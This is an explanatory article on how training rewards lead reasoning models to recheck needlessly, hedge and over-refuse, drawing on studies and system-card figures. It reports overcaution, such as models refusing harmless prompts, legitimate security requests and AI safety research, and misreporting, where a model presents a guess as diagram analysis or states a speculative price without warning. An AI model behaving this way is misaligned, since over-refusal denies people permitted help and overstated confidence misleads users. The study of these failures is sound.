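# How training rewards produce excessive hedging and self-checking in reasoning models

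## Reasoning models, their rewards and the behaviours in question

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace or simply a trace, before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Kimi-k1.5 came soon after. These models often do better on difficult problems than similar models that answer straight away. But Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) warn in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* that longer traces make it easier to mistake deliberation for reliable reasoning.

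The models have also developed unintended habits. They recheck correct work, qualify answers that need no qualification and refuse harmless requests. The scores that developers use in training, and the part of the output each score depends on, explain much, but not all, of this behaviour.

### How a model learns from scores

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. As a result, the same question asked twice usually gets two different responses. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The developer samples several responses to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the better responses more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. The developer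 then repeats the process with other questions, without having to show the model how to solve any of them.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an unusually full account of such a run. The company trained a base model without first giving it worked solutions to imitate, and told it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 sampled responses to each. Over 10,400 steps, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The tags separate the reasoning trace from the answer, so a reward can depend on only one of them.

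### Four kinds of score

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's result with the known solution; for a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this as a reward of zero at every token except the last, which carries a single score for the whole response. A muddled trace that reaches the right answer therefore scores as well as a sound one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from an outcome reward and a score for using the required tags correctly.

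A *process reward* scores each step of the trace. People can provide the scores by marking each step right or wrong. A cheaper method is to have the model finish the solution many times from a given step and score that step by the share of attempts that end correctly. The two methods measure different things, since a correct step may not help the model reach the answer. DeepSeek avoided both learned outcome scorers and learned process scorers for its reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task any better.

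Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers use a *preference reward* from a reward model, a second model that learns from many comparisons to predict which of two responses a human or an AI judge would prefer. Usually, the reward model gives responses A and B the scores s_A and s_B, and training adjusts the scores until 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)) matches the probability that the judge picks A. To build its helpfulness scorer, DeepSeek had another of its models judge each pair of responses four times, shuffling their order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Its safety scorer learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness score depends only on the final summary, while the safety score also depends on the trace.

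A *rule-based safety reward* turns a written policy into a number. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, all at OpenAI, broke their policy into yes-or-no statements about a response: that it contains a short apology, that it declines to comply, that it criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true, and a weighted sum goes on top of the ordinary reward model's score:

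total reward = reward model's score + Σ w_i φ_i

The reward rules depend on the request, so a refusal can raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another. *RUBAS* (2026), which studies agents that can call software tools, includes a simple version of this among its baselines. A response to a harmful prompt earns a reward only if it refuses and calls no tool, while a response to a harmless prompt earns one only if it calls a tool. If the prompts are labelled correctly, refusing therefore earns a reward only on harmful prompts.

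These kinds of reward overlap. A preference score that depends only on the final answer is also an outcome reward, and a single training run may mix several kinds. "Rule-based" also has a second meaning in the literature. Pan and colleagues use it for automatic answer checks, which are outcome rewards and are unrelated to safety.

### From scores to advantages

A common way of turning scores into changes to the model is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and DeepSeek's model card for its V4 series, from 2026, still lists it. For each question the algorithm samples a group of G responses, obtains their scores r_1 to r_G, and computes an advantage for each:

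A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Under an outcome reward, every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Training then makes each token in the first two responses more likely and each token in the last two less likely, regardless of what each token contributed to the result.

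Because the comparison is relative, the same score can mean different things in different groups. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the right responses get about +0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73, so a rare failure weighs heavily. When all four are right, the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between graded scores. If a reward model gives 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.79, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for two right answers and two wrong ones scored 1, 1, 0 and 0.

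With a process reward, GRPO normalises the step scores the same way. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so tokens in one response can have different advantages. With either kind of reward, GRPO limits the gain from changing a response's probability in a single update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The original formula also divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token counts for less in a longer response.

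### The three behaviours

A model asked "What is 17 + 26?" might produce this trace: "That is 43. Wait, let me check: 20 + 26 is 46, minus 3 is 43. By columns, 7 + 6 is 13, carry the 1, so 43. And backwards, 43 − 26 is 17. Yes, 43." It then answers "43". A recheck is a passage in which the model verifies a result it already has, and this trace contains three. All three are confirmatory because they leave the result unchanged. If the model had first written 33, the first recheck would have been corrective. Rechecks appear mainly in the trace, so a user who reads only the answer waits for them without seeing them.

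Some checking is clearly useful. *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces a trace from partway through training in which the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. After squaring the equation into a fourth-degree polynomial, the model breaks off with "Wait, wait" and goes back to the first line. A second look at a problem like that takes little effort and can catch a mistake. Doing the same for 17 + 26 would be overthinking, which means reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer.

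Hedging appears mostly in the answer. A model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" might reply, "It appears that the capital is most likely Canberra, although some sources may differ. For important decisions, please consult an official source." A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, here "it appears", "most likely" and "may". The reply's second sentence is a disclaimer, a warning or caveat attached to an answer. Doubt can also appear in the trace, but a model can state without hedging in its trace that the capital is Canberra and still give the answer above.

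The same wording would be appropriate in reply to someone who describes a mole and asks whether it is cancer. A hedge is excessive only when the evidence does not call for it. Nyandwi and colleagues use "confidence calibration" to mean the desirable state in which certainty matches the strength of the reasoning. By their definition, a model is poorly calibrated if it is either underconfident or overconfident.

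The last behaviour is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. For example, a user asks "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" and the model replies "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing." *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the developers' own working definition, which counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer was available. The refusal appears in the answer, but a reasoning model may prepare it in the trace, for instance by writing that the word "kill" suggests violence. Developers want models to refuse requests for real harm but no others, since a model that refused every prompt would be, as *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) puts it, "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

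### How researchers count them

Researchers usually measure rechecking by counting the tokens after the first correct answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, the question in the title. It produced 13 solutions, including some that used binary and Roman numerals. The first solution was correct and took 39 of the 901 tokens, so the response had an "outcome efficiency" of 4.3%. The average over a test set counts every question the model never gets right as zero, so it depends on accuracy as well as brevity. For example, a model that always gives one solution and stops has an average efficiency equal to its accuracy.

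Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, use a language model to find every point in a trace where a candidate answer appears, right or wrong, and treat everything after the first as reflection. Human checkers accepted 94% of 426 such findings. They class a recheck as confirmatory if the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses a cruder marker, the words "Wait" and "But", although "But" also opens many sentences that involve no checking. Measures that depend on the correct answer also use information the model didn't have, so some of what they count as waste was reasonable doubt when the model wrote it.

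Searching for words such as "possibly" or "it seems" is an easy way to count hedges, but it cannot separate warranted hedges from unnecessary ones. Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o label whether each response expressed doubt and, separately, whether its certainty matched its reasoning. A manual check of 120 traces agreed with 95.1% of the labels for the main behaviours. However, GPT-4o was given the correct answer, so its labels for whether the certainty was appropriate may have depended partly on whether the response was correct.

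Researchers measure over-refusal by how often a model refuses harmless prompts that sound risky. XSTest has 250 of these, 25 in each of ten types, including words with a second, innocent meaning, figures of speech, violence inside video games, questions about history, and the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts with as few changes as possible, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". These reveal whether a model scores well only because it complies with everything. Röttger and colleagues sorted the responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In a partial refusal, a model might object to "killing time" at the airport and then suggest ways to do it.

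OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 safe prompts in ten categories, and was built mostly with language models. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five that only sound harmful, and three others voted on which of the rewritten prompts were safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful. They added 600 toxic prompts as a control and selected a hard subset of about 1,000 safe prompts that several leading models had refused. They detect refusals by keyword on the full set and use GPT-4 as the judge on the hard and toxic sets.

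*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tests 21 models on both collections and reports an over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts that a model refuses. This rate measures how a model handles borderline wording. It would badly overstate how often ordinary users meet refusals, because prompts drawn at random from standard datasets produce very few, as Cui and colleagues point out.

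## How often current models recheck, hedge and refuse, and whether it helps

Reasoning models express doubt three to seven times as often as ordinary models from the same families, but their doubtful responses are no more likely to be correct. Nyandwi and colleagues reported this in August 2026, after using GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from 15 models. Eight were reasoning models, and the other seven were mostly "instruct" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to write a long reasoning trace before answering. All 15 are free to download and small by current standards, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered about 1,000 questions from three of six benchmarks, which ranged from visual puzzles to competition mathematics and exam questions in 14 subjects. Three of the six benchmarks included images.

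### Which behaviours go with right answers

For every response, GPT-4o marked nine behaviours as present or absent. The researchers then computed the "lift" of each behaviour b:

lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

For example, the text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when their confidence matched the strength of their reasoning and 20.0% of the time when it did not, so calibrated confidence has a lift of 79.6 percentage points. The table shows four of the nine behaviours. Its last column comes from a separate test, described below, that compares responses to the same question.

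| Behaviour | Share of responses, reasoning models | Share of responses, ordinary models | Lift, text only | Lift, with images | Same-question difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | −16.1 | +0.6 |
| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 | +26.7 |
| Calibrated confidence | 66% (MATH-500) | 68% (MATH-500) | +79.6 | +72.2 | +30.5 |

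Reasoning models express doubt, test hypotheses and correct themselves far more than ordinary models do. Their longer responses leave more room for any behaviour, which explains part of the gap. But among text responses of similar length, reasoning models still did more of all three in every length band except the shortest. They are no better at matching their confidence to their reasoning, although this has by far the highest lift of the four behaviours.

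Lift is a correlation, so a lift of −14 does not mean that expressing doubt lowers a model's accuracy by 14 points. Models may express doubt more often on hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, whether or not it expresses doubt, and that it expresses doubt on a quarter of the easy questions and three quarters of the hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, 67.5% of its doubtful responses are right, compared with 82.5% of the others. The lift is −15 points, even though expressing doubt has no effect on accuracy in this example.

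Nyandwi and colleagues controlled for problem difficulty by sampling eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B and comparing responses to the same problem. Responses that expressed doubt were about as accurate as the others in the reasoning version of the model (+0.6 points) but 9.4 points less accurate in the instruct version. Responses in which the model corrected itself were 26.7 points more accurate in the reasoning version and 7.8 points more accurate in the instruct version. The comparison does not control for how well a particular attempt was going, so it cannot establish causation.

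Self-correction here means revising an earlier step, so it includes corrective rechecks but not confirmatory ones. It helps mostly when an attempt has gone wrong. Among responses with at least one reasoning failure, those with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end correctly. Self-correction may account for much of reasoning models' advantage in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they reached the right answer in 40.8% of the responses that contained a failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. But on LogiQA2, a logic test that rewards quick recognition of an argument's form, ordinary models did better, at 58.4% compared with 54.1%.

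Because GPT-4o had the right answers, its labels for calibrated confidence may partly reflect correctness. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the label does not simply follow correctness, because GPT-4o found calibrated confidence in only 3.4% of the text responses that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. However, GPT-4o also judged which reasoning was bad. Its labels for doubt are more reliable, because phrases such as "I'm not sure" are easy to recognise. Three other AI judges agreed fairly closely with GPT-4o's doubt labels, with kappa scores of 0.71 to 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

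One small experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step and add caveats even when fairly confident. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on a harder set of mathematics questions. A different prompt asked the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, use the right subject knowledge, and look for missing information. With that prompt, accuracy rose to 90.6% on MATH-500 and 62.0% on the harder set. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the differences were too small to be significant. Each prompt changed several things at once, so the drop may not come from the doubt alone, but the results don't support the idea that more hedging makes a model more careful.

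In a family of image-reading models, the share of reasoning responses that expressed doubt fell from 66.7% at 2 billion parameters to 43.7% at 32 billion. Self-correction remained common, appearing in 61.3% of the largest reasoning model's responses, compared with 11.3% of its instruct counterpart's. But its lift fell from 30.0 points to 5.9, presumably because larger models make fewer mistakes that need correcting but keep revising anyway. Nyandwi and colleagues also tested seven frontier models from five providers on GPQA's hardest subset and found the same ranking of behaviours by lift in the models' visible responses.

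Hedging and self-correction can also appear before reinforcement learning starts. Nyandwi and colleagues tested two public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 that had so far learned only to imitate example responses. The reasoning checkpoint expressed doubt in 33.1% of its responses and corrected itself in 34.5%, while the instruct checkpoint did each in 1.0%. Rewards given to OLMo-3 cannot explain that gap, although earlier rewards may have shaped whichever models wrote its examples.

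### Most rechecks change nothing

Expressed doubt is only a rough sign of rechecking. To study the rechecks themselves, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, split traces from four open reasoning models into steps. They had GPT-5 mark a step as reflective only if the reasoning model was explicitly monitoring, judging or revising its own reasoning. Reflective steps often made up about a third of the trace or more. GPT-5 then separated rechecks from "rethinks", in which the model changes its approach to the problem.

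For Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of reflective steps were rechecks, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed earlier work. If a third of a 100-step trace is reflective and half of those steps are rechecks, the trace contains about 17 rechecks, of which roughly one to three correct anything.

Checking can be worthwhile even with a low success rate, since one caught error can decide the final answer. But the models also target their checks poorly, doing proportionally more on easier problems, where mistakes are less likely. All four had their highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, which is easier than the AIME competition problems in the same study. Rechecks also made up a larger part of Qwen3-8B's reflection on the easier sets.

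Long and colleagues also tested what happens when a model skips some of its checks. They collected past rechecks and labeled each by whether it had fixed an error. When the model began a new recheck, their system looked up similar cases. If those had almost always confirmed the earlier result, the system inserted a short text steering the model to the next step. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, and accuracy rose slightly on some datasets. Many routine rechecks were therefore unnecessary. The experiment does not show that a model could do without all rechecks, because the system did not interrupt the kinds that had often found errors.

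Unneeded reasoning is easiest to see on simple questions. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on grade-school arithmetic, date calculations, logic puzzles and factual questions. Some were Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so the researchers could compare the two modes in the same model. On simple questions, the models took five to twenty times as long with reasoning as without it, for little or no gain.

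| Task for Qwen3-235B-A22B | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Words without trace | Words with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade word problems | 97.4% | 100.0% | 47 | 320 |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Date calculations, easiest level | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Date calculations, hardest level | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only in a narrow middle range, because easy tasks don't need it and the hardest are too hard for the model even with it. Their figures support the claim about easy tasks better than the claim about the hardest ones. With reasoning, the model gained almost 37 points on the hardest date problems, more than at any easier level, though it still failed more than half of them.

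To see what fills the long traces, they also had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide traces from four of the larger models into sections that each reached an answer. It labelled how each section related to the earlier ones, for instance as verification, correction or a new approach. Two patterns were common. In "Explorer", the model may find the right answer early but keeps trying alternatives. In "Late Landing", it works towards a single answer and settles on it near the end. The researchers name excessive verification and excessive exploration as the main drivers of overthinking. The labels describe what the extra text contains but don't explain why the model writes it.

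### How often further reasoning spoils a right answer

Most extra reasoning only takes more time, but some of it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each trace after every step and added a fixed sentence that made the model answer immediately. They looked for the first cut that gave the right answer. If the full trace still ended with a wrong answer, they counted it as "harmful overthinking".

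Qwen3 answered 55.8% of GPQA questions correctly with its full traces, but gave the right answer at some point on 77.9%. The difference, 22.1% of all questions, is the rate of harmful overthinking. On the 2025 AIME problems, the model was right at the end on 58.3% and at some point on 91.7%, a rate of 33.3%. Another language model, InternS1, had rates of 20.3% on GPQA and 33.3% on AIME. Among five models that reason about images, the rate ranged from 3.9% on a test of diagrams to more than 20% on difficult visual mathematics.

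These rates probably overstate how often a model abandons an answer it had worked out. GPQA is multiple-choice, and the average Qwen3 trace on it had about 125 steps. A model that switches among four options for that long will often land on the right one by chance. Nobody could get the full gain in practice either, since stopping at the first right answer requires knowing which answer is right.

Luck cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the image tests, among questions that the model solved at some point, harmful overthinking occurred on 24% of those with free-form answers and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 33.3% is a rough figure.

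The result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that reflection after a model's first candidate answer rarely changes the answer, because the two studies count different answers. Kang and colleagues looked for answers that the model wrote unprompted, whereas Caldarella and colleagues made the model answer at every step. A model might therefore lean towards the right answer early, lose it before writing it down, and then confirm a wrong answer several times.

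Shortening traces is not enough to prevent harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping the image models once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. The average trace fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Apparently the rule often stopped a model at a wrong answer that the model would later have corrected. An AI judge also sorted 4,842 harmful traces by the kind of error responsible. Most errors were misreadings of the image or faulty logic, and few were calculation mistakes.

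### What Anthropic reports about refusals

Developers can also test models whose parameters outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and known problems, with each major Claude release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, give refusal rates for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. They also give the share of harmful prompts to which a model responded without helping to cause harm.

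| Model | Harmless prompts refused, no system prompt | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai | Harmful prompts answered safely, no system prompt | Harmful prompts answered safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.99% | 97.71% | 98.29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 97.46% | 98.79% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.65% | 99.20% |
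| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Refusal rates on harmless prompts are all low, but they do not fall steadily from one model to the next. Sonnet 5 refused more harmless prompts than Sonnet 4.6, the model it replaced. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to prompts about explosives, including ones about safety procedures and regulation. But without a system prompt, Opus 5 refused about a quarter as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.8.

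A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The one on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, includes safety instructions. With that prompt, Sonnet 5 refused 1.54% of harmless requests, up from 0.59% without it, while its unsafe responses to harmful requests fell from 3.35% to 0.80%. Both results come from the same trained model, so the extra refusals came from the instructions rather than a difference in rewards, though training may have taught Sonnet 5 to follow such instructions. A user who is refused on a website can't tell how much of the refusal comes from the model's training and how much from the site's prompt.

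Comparisons without a system prompt may favor Fable 5, because it always writes a reasoning trace, while the Sonnet and Opus figures combine runs with and without one. Staff who tried early versions of Sonnet 5 complained of needless refusals and preachiness, "especially with thinking disabled". Their reports are informal, but they count against the idea that long deliberation causes Claude's refusals.

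A model with a low average refusal rate can also refuse much more often in particular fields. In tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked several Claude models to help with AI safety research. Its results, as reproduced by Anthropic, show that Opus 5 never fully refused but partly refused in 11.1% of cases, against 9.4% for Opus 4.8 and 7.2% for Mythos 5, a more restricted model of the same generation as Fable 5. A researcher in that field would therefore encounter partial refusals far more often than the 0.09% rate in the table.

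### Hedging, discouragement and indecision in Claude

There is less evidence on hedging. Anthropic's staff complained of "excessive hedging on factual questions and information extraction tasks" by Sonnet 5, but the system card gives no figure for how often this happened. The closest measurement is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in which a model may decline to answer. Sonnet 5 declined 26.6% of the questions, more than any earlier Claude model in the comparison, while Mythos 5 declined 5.7%.

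Some of that caution helped. Sonnet 5 gave wrong answers to 26.5% of the questions, down from 35.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Judging by the two models' net scores (right answers minus wrong ones), the share of right answers fell by only about two points. Declining a question is different from hedging an answer to it. Anthropic also says Sonnet 5's training run became "unhealthy" in its second half, so the high rate of declining may partly reflect a technical fault in training.

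Anthropic also measures what it calls "wet blanket" behaviour, meaning an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Another Claude model, acting as an investigator, runs about 2,900 sessions with the tested model, and a judge model scores each one. The scores depend on the scenarios, so they are useful only for comparing models. In this audit, Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests about as often as Sonnet 4.6, but its wet-blanket score was slightly worse, a change that a count of refusals would miss. Anthropic suggests the worse score may be linked to the fall in Sonnet 5's sycophancy, the habit of praising or agreeing with the user too readily. Opus 5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 for discouragement and was slightly more condescending than either.

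An automated review of tens of thousands of Sonnet 5's training transcripts found many long chains in which the model repeatedly went over the same points. In one, it had to decide whether two graphs (networks of points joined by edges) had the same structure. It counted 12 edges in the first graph, G1, and 11 in the second, then wrote, "Actually let's recount G1 — maybe some edges I assumed are wrong." The recount gave 11. The model then added an edge to return to 12 and found that the graphs still did not match. In this checking loop, each count cast doubt on the one before, and the model had no way to settle which was right.

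Another transcript shows that a model can express doubt in its trace and leave it out of the answer. A user wanted the price of three water heaters from certain online catalogues and asked for only the dollar figure. Sonnet 5 had no access to the catalogues. In its trace, it called its estimates "pure speculation" and moved between $7,497 and $8,700. It then replied "$8,400.00" with no warning. A hedge would have been appropriate, but the requested format left no room for one.

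Opus 5 checks too much and hedges too little. Staff reported that it kept reconsidering its answers and rechecking results it had already verified, particularly at higher effort settings, which let it reason for longer. Outside testers found that it sometimes did worse at those settings. Yet both groups also complained of overconfident claims that the model later retracted. Anthropic ran an automated review of summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest worrying finding was that Opus 5 stated answers more confidently than its reasoning trace could support. In a puzzle about folding a cube, for instance, its trace amounted to a guess that the usual answer is B, but its reply presented B as the result of analyzing the diagram.

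This makes it hard to explain all the unwanted habits by a single trait such as caution. If Opus 5 were simply too cautious, its answers should also contain too many hedges. A model can evidently learn to keep checking in its trace but sound certain in its answer. However, Anthropic says that some of the staff reports do not match its own measurements, and the training transcripts come from practice tasks rather than customer conversations.

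### Refusals by the model and blocks by classifiers

Some apparent refusals come from classifiers rather than the main model. Classifiers are separate programs that developers often add to detect dangerous content in a conversation. On Opus 5, a classifier can end the conversation or pass the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The user may see only that the request failed or that the answer was poorer than expected. Such a refusal does not result from Opus 5's own reward training, though the classifier may have been trained with a reward.

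On CyberGym, a test that asks models to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7% of the tasks with Anthropic's safeguards off and on none with them on. This drop doesn't measure over-refusal, because attackers could misuse the same skill. But anyone who tested the model only with safeguards on might wrongly conclude that training had made it unable or unwilling to do the tasks.

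Classifiers also block harmless work. Opus 5's safeguards stop users from searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, whose source code is not visible, though Anthropic acknowledges that some of those users have innocent reasons. Anthropic changed the rules so that Opus 5's classifiers let users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's blocked, and they also block much less defensive programming work. A developer can change a classifier's rules without retraining the main model.

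Anthropic measured the over-refusal rates in the table above without its additional production safeguards, so the rates exclude these blocks and understate how often a customer's harmless request fails. They measure the models' own behaviour, sometimes under a system prompt.

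## Why scoring only the final answer pays for needless checking

Most of the rechecks that Long and colleagues examined confirmed work that was already right. An outcome reward encourages such checking in two ways. It gives every token in a response the same credit, including tokens that contributed nothing, which makes useless checking hard to train away. It also doesn't penalize length, so training keeps favoring more checks as long as they fix more answers than they spoil.

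### One score for the whole response

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, reaches the right answer at token 400 and uses the other 600 to check it. If half the responses in its group are right, every token in this response has an advantage of +1, so each of the 600 checking tokens gets as much reinforcement as each of the 400 that led to the answer.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, point out that rewarding the final answer makes the text after it more likely only when text of that kind tends to appear in high-scoring responses.

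Even then, the gains can cancel. Suppose a model that has just found the right answer rechecks it 70% of the time and stops 30% of the time, and scores 1 either way. A sampled recheck makes rechecking likelier and a sampled stop makes stopping likelier, each with a push proportional to the probability of the option not taken. Leaving aside GRPO's division by response length, the average push towards rechecking is

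0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

All of these rechecks occur in successful responses, but on average training makes rechecking neither more nor less common. With a limited number of samples, it may become more or less common by chance, but it increases steadily only if it raises the score.

Checking sometimes does help the model reach the right answer, and then the shared credit is useful. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat reasoning as a series of attempts, after each of which the model either stops or tries again. Because the same advantage weights the training updates for both the attempts and these decisions, the model can learn when to stop as well as how to solve the problem. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and another to imitate worked examples that included reflection, both on four-digit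 by five-digit multiplication. The reinforcement-trained copy got 90% of three-digit by six-digit problems right, compared with 49% for the other copy. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the scores were 34% and 0%.

Both copies nearly always kept their right answers. On unfamiliar problem sizes, however, the reinforcement-trained copy still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, while the imitator's rejection rate fell towards zero. Rejecting wrong answers matters a great deal when attempts often fail. A model that gets 20% of its attempts right, keeps every right answer, and rejects half of the wrong ones and retries will end up right 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 33% of the time. The experiment covers one kind of arithmetic, with 100 problems per size, but it shows that training on an outcome reward alone can produce checks that work.

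### When a recheck pays

*Confidence v.s. Critique*, a paper from 2024, splits a model's accuracy after self-correction into the right answers it keeps and the wrong answers it fixes (*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) calls these abilities confidence and critique). The same split gives the value of a single recheck. Let p be the probability that the current answer is right, f the probability that a recheck fixes a wrong answer, and s the probability that it spoils a right one. Then

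gain = (1 − p) × f − p × s

As an illustrative example, suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p = 0.95, and a recheck fixes a wrong answer with probability f = 0.3 and spoils a right one with probability s = 0.005. Rechecking then fixes the answer in 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 of cases and spoils it in 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00475, a net gain of about one right answer per hundred responses. About 98% of rechecks make no difference to whether the answer is right, but an outcome reward still favours rechecking every time because it doesn't penalise the useless rechecks.

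The gain falls to zero when p = f / (f + s), which here is 0.3 / 0.305, or about 0.984. Above that, rechecking lowers accuracy. At p = 0.99, it fixes 0.3% of answers and spoils 0.495%, so accuracy drops by about 0.2 percentage points.

A model that could accurately estimate its chance of being right would recheck when that chance was 0.95 and stop when it was 0.99. Suppose instead that the model can't distinguish the two cases and meets them equally often. Rechecking every time raises its average score by about 0.0042, so training favours always rechecking. Rechecking only at 0.95 would raise the score by 0.0051. The difference is about one right answer per thousand responses, which is a very weak signal for learning when to stop.

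Real models seem to lack this judgement. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often verifies a solution several times and cannot control how long it reasons. Kang and colleagues found that models check more on easier problems than on hard ones, as did Long and colleagues. This is worse than the arithmetic predicts, since a model with no sense of its own confidence should check both equally. Perhaps hard problems leave less room for checking because the first answer comes later in the trace.

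The same reasoning applies to repeated checks. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the fixing and spoiling rates as constant from one round to the next, and reports experiments that support this. In the example, accuracy would then rise from 0.950 to 0.960, 0.967 and 0.972 over three rechecks, approaching a ceiling of 0.984, which is also the break-even point. Each recheck adds less than the one before, but even the tenth adds about 0.0004, which is enough to favor writing it when the reward doesn't penalize extra tokens. If errors that survive one check are also more likely to survive the next, the rechecks lose their value sooner.

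Even a small price on length would change the result. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) writes the training objective as

expected reward − λ × expected length

Outcome rewards that ignore length set the per-token penalty λ to zero. If a recheck takes 100 tokens, a λ of just over 0.0001 outweighs the gain of 0.010. The paper also proves that setting λ to zero leads to overthinking, whichever training algorithm the developer uses. In the paper's model of reasoning, though, verification never helps, so the proof explains only why the reward doesn't discourage further checking. The reward encourages checking because a recheck might fix an error.

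In practice, extra tokens can lower the score, because developers cap the length of a response and one that reaches the cap without an answer normally scores zero. The cap discourages endless checking but does not discourage a few needless rechecks on a short problem.

### Editing out the text after the answer

To look for these effects, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. They used a program to find the first sentence in each trace that contained the right answer. As the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME improved, words related to checking became more common both before and after that point. The earlier checks may well have helped the model find the answer, but the later ones were less useful.

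Both changes appear in the model's answers to one problem, which is to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. Early in training, the model worked out 3 hours and 24 minutes but didn't convert this to minutes. Midway through, it converted the time and answered 204. Late in training, it answered 204, added a check, and gave 204 again.

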